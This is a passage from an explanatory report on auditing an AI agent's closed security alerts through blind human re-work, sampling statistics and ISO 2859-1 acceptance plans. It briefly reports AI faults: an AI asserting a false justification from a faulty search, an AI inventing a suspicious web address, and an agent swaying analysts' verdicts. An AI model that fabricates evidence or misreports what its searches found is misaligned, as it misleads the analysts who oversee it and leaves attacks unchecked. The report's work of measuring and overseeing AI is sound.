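A blind reviewer has to repeat an investigation the AI has already done. In Microsoft's trial, the Control group spent about a third longer on each harmless email than the Aware group, although that difference could be due to chance. A full security case may take much longer to review than an email.

The extra false alarms also take time. The Control group called 35% of harmless emails malicious, and at that rate an audit of 200 harmless closures would send 70 to adjudication. A real audit would probably produce fewer false alarms, because Bono's analysts were judging another company's email and the points system rewarded them for suspecting an attack when in doubt. But a SOC should still allow time for adjudication as well as for the first re-work.

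Working without AI can also make the work worse. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Anthropic trial, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those done with AI. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. The agent swayed the analysts' judgment, but it also prevented many of their mistakes. A blind reviewer might likewise miss a relevant login from another city that the AI had found, and wrongly conclude that the AI had misjudged the case.

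Giving the reviewer the AI's search results without its conclusions saves time, but the reviewer then relies on the AI's bad searches too. In the accountant's case, the AI searched the mailbox log for the wrong identifier and found no forwarding rule. A reviewer given that empty result would have had little reason to search again and might also have closed the case.

Re-working a case with the same AI model as an assistant has a similar drawback. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (KIberblick, 2026), a German account of the trial, reports that the Anthropic researchers' agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when it wasn't assigned a side. A reviewer assisted by the model that closed the case would probably get the same suggestions that led to the closure.

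### Verdict first, disclosure second

A SOC can recover most of the lost evidence by showing it to the analyst later. The analyst first investigates blind and records a verdict, a confidence level and the main evidence. Once the system has locked that entry, the analyst reads the searches and reasoning in the AI's file and records a second verdict.

Researchers already use this order to measure how much people rely on advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the standard design, called the Judge-Advisor System, in which a participant makes a prediction, sees the AI's advice and then makes a final decision. The difference between the two answers measures the effect of the advice. If participants see the advice from the start, there is no first answer to compare with the final one.

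Asking people for their own judgment first can also make them less likely to accept bad advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research in which withholding the AI's recommendation or requiring a prior judgment reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least in one-off decisions. But in a study of 373 people judging the risk of psychiatric violence, three techniques meant to stop them from automatically accepting the AI's advice failed to reduce the bias.

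That failure is acceptable in an audit as long as the disagreement rate is calculated from the first verdict. The second verdict is a much less reliable measure of independent opinion. According to KIberblick, analysts in the Anthropic trial who had already taken a position changed it 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. If a SOC let its analysts withdraw a disagreement after reading the AI's notes, the results would miss some real errors.

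Suppose the analyst in the accountant's case finds the forwarding rule and records "real threat", then reads in the AI's file that the mailbox had no rules and changes the verdict to "harmless". The change might be correct if the file contained new evidence, such as a message from the accountant confirming the rule. Here it would be a mistake, caused by a note that confidently reported the result of a faulty search. The case should go to adjudication either way.

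A change in the other direction can uncover an error that blind comparison would miss. An analyst who overlooked the rule would at first agree with the AI that the login was harmless. The analyst might then open the file, spot the wrong identifier, run the search again and find the rule. The SOC should reopen that case at once but count the discovery separately, because the blind re-work missed the attack.

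The second step adds reading time, and analysts who know that the AI's notes are coming may put less effort into their first verdict. The coordinator can reduce that temptation by disclosing the files in a batch at the end of a shift, except when a possible live attack makes the AI's evidence urgent.

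## How many closed cases must be re-worked?

The precision of the measured error rate depends mainly on how many closed cases the analysts re-work, and very little on what share of all closures those cases make up. Providers usually describe an audit by its sampling rate, such as UnderDefense's 10–20% or Intezer's 5%, but a 20% sample is not necessarily four times as good as a 5% sample.

### Why the percentage matters so little

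In the hypothetical week, the AI closed 9,500 cases, 19 of which were attacks, so the false omission rate was 0.2%. Auditing 5% of the closed cases means re-working 475. At the same rate, a SOC with a tenth as many closures would re-work about 48 cases, and one with ten times as many would re-work 4,750. Both could truthfully advertise a 5% audit, but if neither found an error, the small SOC could rule out only error rates above about 6%, while the large one could rule out anything above about 0.06%.

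The reason lies in the formula for the standard error, which is the typical distance between the error rate in a random sample and the rate among all the closures:

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n) × √(1 − n ÷ N)

Here p is the true error rate, n the number of cases re-worked and N the number closed. N appears only in the second factor, which stays close to 1 unless the sample is a large share of the closures. The factor is 0.97 for 475 cases out of 9,500 and almost exactly 1 for 475 out of 950,000, so a hundred times as many closures raises the standard error by less than 3%. Even a sample of half the closures has a standard error only 29% smaller than a sample of the same size from a very large pool.

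The second factor also applies only to that week's closures. If the SOC wants to know how often its AI makes mistakes in general, only n matters, because the week's 9,500 closures are themselves a sample of the AI's work.

### When the audit finds no errors

Suppose the analysts re-work 475 cases and recognise every attack among them. On average the sample contains 0.95 attacks. Each case has a 99.8% chance of being harmless, so the chance that all of them are is

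0.998⁴⁷⁵ ≈ 0.39

Reynolds describes a strict rule at Wirespeed under which one missed threat fails the batch. With a sample of 475, even that rule would pass this week's closures 39% of the time, although the AI misses 19% of attacks. Real analysts overlook some attacks, so the true pass rate would be higher.

A clean sample does put a ceiling on the error rate. To find it, one looks for the rate at which a clean sample would be a 5% fluke:

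(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the **rule of three**. An error rate above 3 ÷ n would have produced at least one error in more than 95% of samples. Drug regulators rely on the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

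| Cases re-worked | Chance of finding no error at a true rate of 0.2% | 95% upper bound if none is found | Missed attacks this allows in 9,500 closures | Miss rate this allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 3% | 285 | 78% |
| 475 | 39% | 0.63% | 60 | 43% |
| 1,900 | 2% | 0.16% | 15 | 16% |
| 5,000 | under 0.01% | 0.06% | 6 | 7% |

The last column adds the 81 attacks that the AI escalated, so if the closed cases contained 60 attacks, the AI would have missed 60 of 141, or 43%.

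The lower rows of the table slightly overstate the number of possible missed attacks, because 1,900 and 5,000 cases are a large part of 9,500. Correcting for this would reduce the figures from 15 to 13 and from 6 to 4. A standard from ASTM (2023) for upper bounds of this kind treats finite lots separately and can also allow for a known rate of inspection mistakes.

The rule of three can also be used to choose a sample size. If the true error rate is 0.2%, a SOC needs to re-work about 1,500 cases (3 ÷ 0.002) to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

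### Intervals for a handful of errors

Now suppose the 475 re-works turn up one missed attack. The estimated false omission rate is 1 ÷ 475, or 0.21%, and the SOC needs a range to go with it. The formula in most textbooks is the normal interval, also called the Wald interval:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For one error in 475 cases, the normal-approximation formula gives a 95% interval of −0.20% to 0.62%, although an error rate can't be negative. The more serious fault appears when the analysts find no errors. The estimated error rate and its standard error are then both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the AI makes no errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults when they computed intervals for language models on a test of 20 questions. Bootstrapping, which draws repeated samples from the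 results already collected, doesn't fix the second fault, because resampling 475 correct closures never produces a wrong one. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrapping for small evaluations.

A bigger sample doesn't reliably solve the problem. A 95% interval should contain the true rate in 95% of samples. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the normal interval does this when the true rate is 0.5%. With 591 cases, it contains the true rate in 94.5% of samples, but with 592 it does so in only 79.2%. The drop comes from samples with exactly one error, which make up about 15% of the total. The upper limit of their interval is about 2.96 ÷ n, where n is the number of cases, and it falls just below 0.5% when n reaches 592. At a true rate of 0.2% and 475 cases,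 the normal interval contains the true rate in only 61% of samples, because it misses whenever the sample has no errors.

The Wilson interval avoids this by working backwards. For each possible true rate, it asks whether the observed result would be surprising, using the spread that this rate would produce rather than the spread in the sample. With z = 1.96, the limits are

[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

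For one error in 475, the interval is centred on 0.61% and extends 0.57 percentage points on either side, from 0.04% to 1.18%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of an approximation. Its upper limit is the error rate at which a sample this size would contain at most one error 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which it would contain at least one error 2.5% of the time. Here the interval is 0.005% to 1.17%.

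At a true rate of 0.2%, the Wilson interval contains that rate in about 93% of samples of 475 and the Clopper–Pearson interval in about 98%. Clopper–Pearson coverage never falls below 95%, but the interval is often wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson for that reason, and McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, also find that it performs best overall. The *Confidence intervals* page of NIST's statistics handbook gives the exact method for use when failures are very few. A SOC that would rather overstate its uncertainty than understate it can use Clopper–Pearson. The difference between the two intervals is small here compared with the error from using the normal interval.

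When a sample has no errors, both intervals give slightly higher upper limits than the rule of three because they are two-sided, while the rule puts the whole 5% risk at the upper end. For no errors in 100 cases, McGrath and Burke give upper limits of 3.62% for Clopper–Pearson and 3.70% for Wilson, compared with 3% under the rule.

One error in 475 re-worked cases gives a Wilson interval of 4 to 112 attacks among the week's 9,500 closures. The AI escalated another 81 attacks, so its miss rate could be anywhere from 4% to 58%.

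These calculations assume that the coordinator draws each case separately. If the coordinator instead picked a few customers and re-worked all their closures, 475 cases could provide far less information, because one faulty search may have spoiled dozens of them. Bowyer and colleagues describe the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. Drawing cases separately avoids this problem for the week sampled, but it can't show whether another faulty search will occur the next week.

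### Intezer's two-point margin

According to Tevet, Intezer's weekly 5% review, together with customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, gives its quality measurements a 95% confidence level with a margin of error under 2%. How many cases does that take? Under the normal formula, it depends on the error rate:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ 0.02²

At an error rate of 50%, the formula gives a sample size of 2,401 cases. At 2% it gives about 188, but the two-point margin is then as large as the rate itself, so the range is 0% to 4%. At 0.2% it gives 19 cases, and a sample that small would contain no errors 96% of the time. In an extreme example from McGrath and Burke, a fixed margin of four points and an event that happens once in 10,000 cases produce an absurd sample size of one.

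They suggest setting the margin at between 10% and 50% of the rate instead. For a false omission rate of 0.2%, even the widest margin, 0.1 percentage points, requires about 7,700 re-works. At 475 a week, that takes 16 weeks, and the result is only useful if the AI and the mix of alerts stay much the same throughout.

Intezer's claim is plausible if it refers to overall accuracy. The company processed more than 25 million alerts in 2025, according to its press release (Intezer, 2026). At that volume, 5% is about 24,000 alerts a week, enough for a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points even at an error rate of 50%. The customer ratings can't be included in that calculation because customers choose which verdicts to rate, and the formula only works for random samples.

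The margin of error can be small overall but large for missed threats. In *3 Critical Metrics for Evaluating AI SOC Solutions*, Tevet (2025) reports that Intezer's AI was 97.7% accurate on harmless alerts and 93.45% on real threats in 2024. A two-point margin on the accuracy for real threats requires a sample containing about 590 of them. If 1% of alerts are attacks, as in the hypothetical week, analysts would need to review about 59,000 random alerts to find that many. Tevet doesn't give the number of alerts behind either figure or say which measurements the margin applies to.

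*Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a reporting guideline, quotes a Swedish study of hospital records as an example of how to plan a sample. The researchers expected preventable harm in about 5% of admissions and wanted a margin of one percentage point, so they chose a sample of 2,000. They drew extra records because they expected 10% to be missing or incomplete. A SOC could likewise start from the error rate it expects and the precision it needs, then add cases to make up for deleted logs.

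### Sampling risky closures more heavily

A simple random sample consists mostly of routine closures. If 500 of the week's 9,500 closures involve something especially sensitive, such as administrators' accounts, a 5% sample includes only about 25 of them. The coordinator can correct this by dividing the closures into strata and sampling each at its own rate. Bortoluzzi describes a similar system at InfoGuard, where cases are grouped by sensor type and criticality, each group has its own review quota, and critical cases are far more likely to be chosen.

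Suppose the coordinator spends the same 475 re-works as follows:

| Stratum | Closed | Re-worked | Errors found | Closures each re-work represents | Estimated missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 500 | 200 | 4 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Other | 9,000 | 275 | 1 | 32.7 | 33 |
| Total | 9,500 | 475 | 5 | | 43 |

The coordinator has to weight each error by the number of closures it represents, because high-risk cases make up a far larger share of the sample than of all closures. The four high-risk errors then represent 10 missed attacks and the one ordinary error represents 33, so the estimated error rate is 43 ÷ 9,500, or about 0.45%. Dividing the 5 errors by the 475 re-works without weighting gives 1.05%, which is too high.

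The estimate can still be far from the true rate. Suppose 10 of the week's 19 missed attacks were in the high-risk stratum and 9 in the other. The expected number of errors among the 200 high-risk re-works is then four. The 275 re-works from the other stratum would contain at least one error about a quarter of the time, and when they do, the estimate is at least double the true rate. If the analyst had overlooked the one attack found among those 275, the estimate would have been 0.11%.

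An interval for a weighted rate has to account for this. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* adapts the Wilson formula by replacing n with an effective sample size, the number of simple random draws that would give the same precision. For this audit, the effective sample size is about 370 rather than 475, and the interval is roughly 0.1% to 1.8%.

The coordinator has given up some precision in the overall rate, but the SOC learns much more about the closures where a mistake would do the most harm. It found four attacks in the high-risk stratum and estimates the rate there at 2%, with a Wilson interval of 0.8% to 5.0%. With a simple random sample of 475, it would have found an average of 0.5 attacks in that stratum.

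Dividing the sample further, by alert type, customer or time of day, leaves fewer re-works in each stratum and makes each stratum's error rate less certain. If the coordinator spread 475 re-works evenly over 20 alert types, each type would get about 24. Finding no errors in those 24 would still leave an error rate of up to about 12% possible for that type.

### Small customers and pooled rates

Customers want to know how often the AI is wrong about their own alerts, but many can't measure this precisely. For a customer with 100 closures a week, a 5% sample is 5 cases a week, or 260 a year. If the true error rate is 0.2%, there is a 59% chance that a year of audits finds no errors, which would show only that the rate is probably below 1.2%. Finding one error would give an estimate of 0.38%, nearly twice the true rate, and finding more would put the estimate further off.

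If the SOC re-worked all 5,200 of the customer's closures in a year, it would find about ten missed attacks and know exactly how often the AI had failed that year. But ten errors in 5,200 closures are consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from 0.09% to 0.35%, so the customer would have only a rough idea of what to expect next year.

Hospital ratings have the same problem. *Measuring Hospital Performance Using Mortality Rates* discusses Ellenville Regional Hospital, where 2 of 42 pneumonia patients died in 2013. That is 4.76%, more than double the 2.06% expected for such patients, but a hospital with normal care would have at least two such deaths in 21% of years. If a hospital ten times the size had the same death rate, with 20 deaths among 420 patients, the probability of at least that many deaths under normal care would be 0.06%. A security customer whose audit shows twice the average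 error rate first needs to know how many cases the rate is based on.

Providers make up for small samples by pooling cases across customers. Intezer (2025) says that its team investigates randomly selected alerts "across customer environments". Pooling can produce a precise average, but the average may not describe any particular customer.

A hypothetical provider has 100 customers of equal size and 95,000 closures in total. For 95 customers, the false omission rate is 0.1%. The other five use an email system whose logs the AI can't search properly, and their rate is 2.1%. The pooled rate is 0.2%, and a 5% sample of 4,750 cases would measure it fairly well. But the five customers couldn't tell from the pooled rate that their closures are 21 times as likely to be wrong as everyone else's.

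Breaking the sample down by customer would not reliably identify the five badly served customers either. Each customer contributes about 48 cases, so on average three of the five and four of the other 95 would have at least one error in the sample. The provider would do better to group customers by something that could plausibly cause errors, such as the email system. Together, the five would have about 240 re-works and around five errors, compared with about 4,500 re-works and four or five errors for the rest. This only works if someone thinks of the right grouping, so the details of each error matter as much as the count.

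Pooling also gives the most weight to the customers with the most alerts. If one large bank generates half of a provider's closures, half the sample comes from that bank, and a small manufacturer learns mostly how the AI performs at a bank.

Large customers have less need for pooling. Intezer (2025) reported more than 150 enterprise customers in a November 2025 press release. With 25 million alerts a year across those customers, reviewing 5% would cover about 160 alerts a week for the average customer, or more than 8,000 a year. That is enough to estimate an error rate of 0.2% to within about half its value.

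### What the re-works cost

At 20 minutes each, 475 re-works take about 158 hours a week, the full-time work of four analysts. Investigating all 500 escalated cases at the same pace would take 167 hours, so a 5% audit would almost double the SOC's human workload. Checking all 9,500 closures would take nearly 3,200 hours.

Twenty minutes per case may be too low. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a vendor's survey, puts the average investigation at roughly 75 minutes, which would raise the weekly workload to 594 hours. UnderDefense says a senior analyst needs 47 minutes to investigate by hand its example case, a suspicious permission on a finance director's mailbox. Closed cases are probably simpler than average, but a blind re-work also gives up the time saved by AI assistance. Cloud Security Alliance's *New CSA study finds AI improves analyst accuracy, speed and consistency*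 describes a trial with more than 140 participants in which analysts with AI assistance finished their investigations 45–61% faster.

Fully re-working 24,000 Intezer alerts at 20 minutes each would occupy about 200 analysts every week. Either Intezer's reviews are much quicker than that, or the 5% applies to fewer alerts than the company's total.

The audit is a very slow way to catch attacks. With a false omission rate of 0.2%, analysts spend 167 hours re-working 500 cases for each missed attack they find. A SOC that mainly wants to catch more attacks would do better to have its analysts re-work the riskiest closures. A random sample is worth the time because it lets the SOC estimate how many attacks were missed in the cases nobody checked.

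A SOC that can't spare four analysts can spread the re-work over more weeks. One analyst working on nothing else can re-work 120 cases a week, or 1,560 in 13 weeks. If the true false omission rate is 0.2%, the analyst has a 96% chance of finding at least one missed attack. If the analyst finds none, the SOC can set an upper bound of about 0.19% on the false omission rate for those three months.

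## When should the sampling rate rise or fall?

A SOC that always re-works the same number of closures spends as much time checking an AI with a year of good results as one it installed yesterday. Manufacturers vary the amount of checking through acceptance sampling, in which an inspector accepts or rejects a whole batch after examining a random sample. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* traces the best-known rules to the Second World War, when the US military needed a way to accept munitions without inspecting every item. Those rules grew into the international standard ISO 2859-1, whose current edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*, came out in January 2026.

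A plan under the standard has four parts:

- The **batch**, or lot, is a group of items produced under much the same conditions and at about the same time.
- The **sample size** comes from a table and depends on the batch size and an inspection level. Level II is the default, Level I requires fewer items and Level III more.
- The **acceptance number** is the largest number of defective items the sample may contain if the batch is to pass.
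- The **acceptance quality limit (AQL)** is the worst average defect rate, over a series of batches, that still counts as satisfactory.

The method also works for records and administrative procedures, so a SOC can treat a day's closures as a batch. The standard's ancestor, the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), warns that an AQL alone does not show how likely a particular batch is to be accepted, and that it does not give a supplier the right to deliver defective items. A SOC must still respond to a missed attack in a batch that passes.

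### Wirespeed's 20 alerts from 100

MalcomVetter works through a batch of 100 alerts at Wirespeed. At Level II, the standard's tables require a sample of 20. Wirespeed divides errors into three classes, each with its own limit:

| Class | Example | AQL | Errors allowed in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | A missed threat | 0% | 0 |
| Major | A false alarm, or the wrong category | 2.5% | 1 |
| Minor | A wrong detail that doesn't affect the verdict | 4% | 2 |

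If any class exceeds its limit, people re-inspect all 100 alerts.

Suppose the batch consists of 100 closures, and 5 of them are missed threats. The batch passes if all five are among the 80 closures that nobody sampled. The chance of that is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32

So even if the analysts recognise every threat they see, about a third of such batches will pass. Repeating the calculation for other numbers of errors gives the plan's **operating characteristic curve**, which shows how the chance of passing falls as the batch gets worse. These are some points on the curves for Wirespeed's three acceptance numbers:

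| Wrong closures in the batch of 100 | Chance of passing if the sample may contain no errors | At most one error | At most two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 64% | 96% | 100% |
| 5 | 32% | 74% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 36% | 68% |
| 20 | 0.7% | 5% | 18% |

Ideally, the chance of passing would stay at 100% up to the limit and then drop to zero, but only a full inspection can achieve that. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, designers commonly aim for a 95% chance of passing at the AQL and a 10% chance at a defect rate the customer would find unacceptable. By the second criterion, Wirespeed's strictest limit protects customers only against an AI that gets at least a tenth of its closures wrong.

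The 0% limit is also less strict than it sounds. The standard has no AQL of zero, so Wirespeed keeps the sample of 20 and allows no critical errors in it. That plan corresponds to an AQL of 0.65% in the standard's tables. The zero applies only to the sample, so the other 80 alerts may still contain missed threats.

In the hypothetical week, the AI closed 9,500 cases, including 19 attacks. If the coordinator divided these closures into 95 batches of 100, about 96% of the batches would pass. Analysts would re-work 1,900 sampled cases and, on average, about 300 more from failed batches. They would review 23% of the closures and find about the same share of the missed attacks. Re-inspecting failed batches therefore does no better than reviewing the same number of random cases, unless the errors cluster. If one faulty search causes errors throughout a morning's closures, a single error in the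 sample can lead analysts to the rest, which is a good reason to build batches from similar cases.

The coordinator could also treat the whole week as one batch. For an AQL of 0.10%, the standard's normal plan would then require analysts to re-work 125 cases and find no errors. The AI in the example has an error rate of twice the AQL, yet it would pass in 78% of weeks. When it failed, analysts would have to re-inspect the other 9,375 closures, which would take more than 3,000 hours at 20 minutes each. The average workload would be about the same as with small batches, roughly 2,200 cases a week, but few SOCs could handle a full re-inspection all at once. MalcomVetter recommends starting with small batches for this reason.

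### The switching rules

ISO 2859-1 relies on a series of batches to make up for the weakness of a single sample. Inspection starts at the normal level and changes with the results. IFS's *Acceptance Sampling*, a manual for business software, sets out the rules from the 1999 edition, and the chart in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* has the same thresholds:

| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
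| Normal | Tightened | Two of five or fewer consecutive batches fail |
| Tightened | Normal | Five consecutive batches pass |
| Tightened | Discontinued | Five batches fail during tightened inspection |
| Discontinued | Tightened | Quality has improved and the responsible authority approves |
| Normal | Reduced | The switching score reaches 30, production is steady and the responsible authority approves |
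| Reduced | Normal | One batch fails, production becomes irregular, or other conditions justify it |

The switching score rises over a run of good batches. If the acceptance number is 0 or 1, each batch that passes adds two points and a failure resets the score to zero, so reaching the 30 points required for reduced inspection takes 15 passes in a row. With a higher acceptance number, a batch adds three points if it would also have passed at the next stricter AQL, and otherwise resets the score to zero.

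"Discontinued" means the inspector stops accepting batches based on samples. In a SOC, analysts would investigate every case of that kind themselves until engineers fixed the AI.

For the weekly batch of 9,500 closures with an AQL of 0.10%, the sample is 125 under normal inspection, 200 under tightened and 50 under reduced, with no errors allowed in any sample. An AI with a false omission rate of 0.2% fails 22% of normal inspections. Tightened inspection starts after two failures within five weeks, which would take this AI about 12 weeks on average. The rules would therefore eventually tighten inspection of an AI that passes most of its weekly checks, but by then it would have closed more than 200 attacks.

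*Attribute Sampling Plans* warns that using the sampling tables without the switching rules removes the protection the standard is meant to give both the supplier and the customer. MalcomVetter's guide doesn't include the switching rules. It suggests that the SOC stay at Level II, or change level once it has a strong baseline.

The 2026 edition adds a further step, skip-lot inspection, in which the inspector accepts some randomly chosen batches without examining them. Vandenbemden (2026) notes in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* that this may save resources and reduce costs.

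### From Expel's analysts to InfoGuard's AI

Expel described using AQL on its human analysts' work in 2021, although MalcomVetter believed that nobody had used it in cybersecurity before Wirespeed. Peters and Hencinski divided each day's work into three batches and used Level I, which is meant for work already assumed to be good. They checked 20 alerts a day, as well as 5 of 30 investigations and all of the two or three security incidents. Inspectors used a check sheet for each type of work and checked every shift.

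Expel set the limit for each batch at four defects. A batch had at most three incidents, so it could fail only if inspectors counted more than one defect in the same incident. Inspectors still found that analysts investigated activity on Amazon's cloud service in different ways, and Expel automated those investigations as a result.

Expel's later article *How does SOC quality management balance speed and accuracy?* says that AI can now score work against a rubric, so a SOC can check every case instead of a random sample. That would remove the sampling error, but the SOC would then depend on a second AI's judgment. People would still need to re-work a random sample to learn how often the second AI was wrong.

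InfoGuard's programme, which Bortoluzzi described in September 2026, applies the standard to incidents that its analysts handle with AI. A batch contains all such incidents from one customer segment in a given period. InfoGuard separates these incidents by customer risk class, incident type and use case, so a phishing incident at a regulated financial company doesn't share a batch with a minor alert at a small manufacturer.

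The programme has three classes of error:

- Class A errors can cause real harm. They include missing or misclassifying a serious incident, systematically hiding evidence, and breaking a mandatory escalation rule.
- Class B errors are serious but have no immediate effect on security, such as an incomprehensible justification, an undocumented correction or a departure from the prescribed procedure.
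- Class C covers procedural errors.

Each class has its own AQL, very small for Class A and possibly much larger for Class C. An incident with errors in several classes counts under the most serious one, so formal faults can't obscure a missed attack. If batches often fail, InfoGuard takes larger samples and tightens the limits where the problems occur. After a run of good batches, it checks less and may eventually accept some batches without a detailed inspection.

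The reviews have quotas for each group of cases and a mandatory checklist. They run in a separate application that draws a new random sample each calendar week. A dashboard shows the number of cases analysed, the share reviewed, the findings for each group, the rejection rate and the effort involved. The application also keeps a sampling history with each week's review rate, so a manager can't cut the checks unnoticed during a busy month. InfoGuard uses the findings to change escalation rules, train analysts, record typical AI errors and adjust prompts and detection rules.

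Bortoluzzi gives no figures for the AQLs, sample sizes or results. A very low AQL is hard to use with narrowly defined batches, because the Department of Defense's smallest sample for an AQL of 0.10% is 125. If a segment produced only 80 incidents in the period, InfoGuard would have to check all of them to apply that AQL.

### Accepting a batch or estimating an error rate

A pass or fail result determines what to do with one batch, but it is a poor measure of how often the AI is wrong because it omits most of what the analysts found.

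Suppose a provider reports that all 52 of its weekly batches passed last year. If each sample had 125 cases and allowed no errors, the analysts re-worked 6,500 cases without finding an error, and the error rate is probably below 0.05%. If each sample had 20 cases and allowed two errors, the same record could include up to 104 errors in 1,040 re-worked cases, or 10%.

The SOC should therefore record how many cases its analysts re-worked and how many errors they found, whether or not the batch passed. Analysts should also finish every sample, even after the batch has failed. Stopping early saves time but leaves the SOC with incomplete counts from its worst weeks.

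Switching can also make the estimated error rate too high, because bad weeks get larger samples. Say the AI has an error rate of 0.1% for ten weeks, when analysts re-work 50 closures a week, and 1% for two weeks, when they re-work 200. If the number of closures is the same each week, the average error rate is 0.25%. But the analysts would expect to find 4.5 errors in 900 re-works, which gives 0.5%. The coordinator has to weight each week's error rate by that week's number of closures, just as with strata that have different sampling rates.

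### How reduced inspection delays bad news

Reduced inspection follows good past results, but its smaller samples leave the SOC least able to notice a decline. Suppose an AI misses two attacks among its 9,500 closures each week. With a weekly sample of 125, it has about a two-thirds chance of passing 15 weeks in a row and qualifying for reduced inspection, which cuts the sample to 50.

Now an update makes the AI miss 48 attacks a week. This is how quickly the audit would notice:

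| Weekly sample | Chance of finding an error each week | Average wait for the first error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (reduced) | 22% | 4.5 weeks |
| 125 (normal) | 47% | 2.1 weeks |
| 200 (tightened) | 64% | 1.6 weeks |

Under reduced inspection, the AI would close about 215 attacks before the audit found one, compared with about 100 under normal inspection. If the SOC also skipped half the weekly batches at random, the average wait would double to about nine weeks.

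A factory has some protection against this because machines often wear out gradually and reduced inspection is only for steady production, but an AI can change overnight. The standard applies to a series of batches from one producer using one production process, and ISO calls for each process to be treated separately. An updated model is arguably a new process, in which case the 15 passes provide little evidence about it.

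The supplier's incentives also differ. The previous edition of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999) describes rejection as a source of "economic and psychological pressure" on the supplier to maintain quality. A factory's customer can send back a bad batch, but an MDR provider usually inspects its own work and pays for the re-inspection if a batch fails, so it has a reason to classify a doubtful error as minor.

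### A fixed minimum, with more checks after a change

A SOC can sample fewer cases after good results if it keeps to a minimum, however good those results are. The minimum should depend on how large a decline the SOC wants to detect and how soon. By the rule of three, 600 random re-works have a 95% chance of finding at least one error if the false omission rate is 0.5%. Spread over four weeks, that is 150 re-works a week, or 50 hours of work a week at 20 minutes each. These cases must come from all closures, including the alert types on which the AI has done best. Any extra checks on critical cases are in addition to this minimum.

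The SOC should then raise the rate whenever its earlier results may no longer apply:

- **After a model update**, the coordinator resets the switching score and has analysts re-work the 600 cases in the first week instead of over four. Changes to prompts, search tools and log connections count as updates too, so the AI's supplier has to announce them. Dropzone AI, which also cites ISO 2859-1, monitors its results after every update.
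- **When a new customer joins**, the extra checks can cover only that customer's closures. If there are 100 a week, analysts can re-work all of them for the first two weeks in about 67 hours. They may find no missed attacks even if the AI can't read the customer's logs, simply because so few of the alerts are attacks. After locking their verdicts, they should also check whether the AI's searches returned any records.
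- **When a new alert type appears**, analysts can investigate the first 300 alerts themselves while the AI records verdicts that have no effect. If the AI would have closed all 300 and none was an attack, its false omission rate for that type is probably below 1%. A rare type may take months to reach 300, and until then the AI shouldn't close those alerts without review.

A missed attack that a customer discovers is also a reason to check more closures of the same kind, even if every recent batch has passed.

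The standard's test of five consecutive passes is a reasonable basis for ending the extra checks after an update. With 125 re-works in each batch and no errors, the SOC would have 625 clean results and could conclude that the error rate is below about 0.5%. With 20 in each batch, it would have only 100 clean results, and the error rate could still be as high as 3%.

The SOC should write these rules down before it needs them. Bortoluzzi makes the same point about InfoGuard, where predefined rules and measured quality determine the level of inspection, rather than a manager's reaction to a single incident. Without written rules, a SOC is likely to drop the extra checks first when an update falls in a busy week.

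## What does a disagreement rate measure?

The raw disagreement rate counts every re-worked case in which the analyst's verdict differs from the AI's, whether the AI missed an attack, the analyst raised a false alarm or the two applied different definitions to the same facts. The confirmed error rate counts only the cases in which adjudication finds that the AI was wrong. When attacks are rare, the raw disagreement rate can easily be ten times the confirmed error rate.

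### What counts as a disagreement

An analyst and an AI can differ over a case's verdict, severity, required action or justification. Suppose the accountant had created the forwarding rule, and the analyst phoned to check before recording a verdict. The analyst and the AI would both call the case harmless, but the analyst might give it a higher severity and recommend that the company block forwarding to outside addresses. The AI's justification, that the mailbox had no new rules, would be false. This case would contain no disagreement if the audit compared only verdicts, but three if it also compared severity, action and justification.

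The field study *It is Not Yet Another Tool* shows how much the definition matters. Its researchers compared the AI's draft with the analyst's final report for 108 tickets at a university SOC:

| What counts as a disagreement | Tickets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One said malicious and the other benign | 7 | 6% |
| Any difference in verdict, including "uncertain" | 36 | 33% |
| The analyst removed the action the AI recommended | 34 | 31% |
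| The analyst used none of the AI's text | 10 | 9% |

Most of the gap between 6% and 33% comes from tickets the AI marked uncertain. It marked 40 this way, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from the same alert, about a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students on a university network routinely do this, but none of the AI's tools could provide that information.

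Only one of the seven outright conflicts was a clear AI error, so treating all seven as AI errors would overstate the number of clear errors sevenfold. The other six were judgment calls, and five of those were about how much an internet address's clean reputation should count against a detection rule that had flagged the traffic. Comparing verdicts also missed some faults. On one ticket, the AI named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and the analyst discovered that the AI had made it up only by asking where it had come from.

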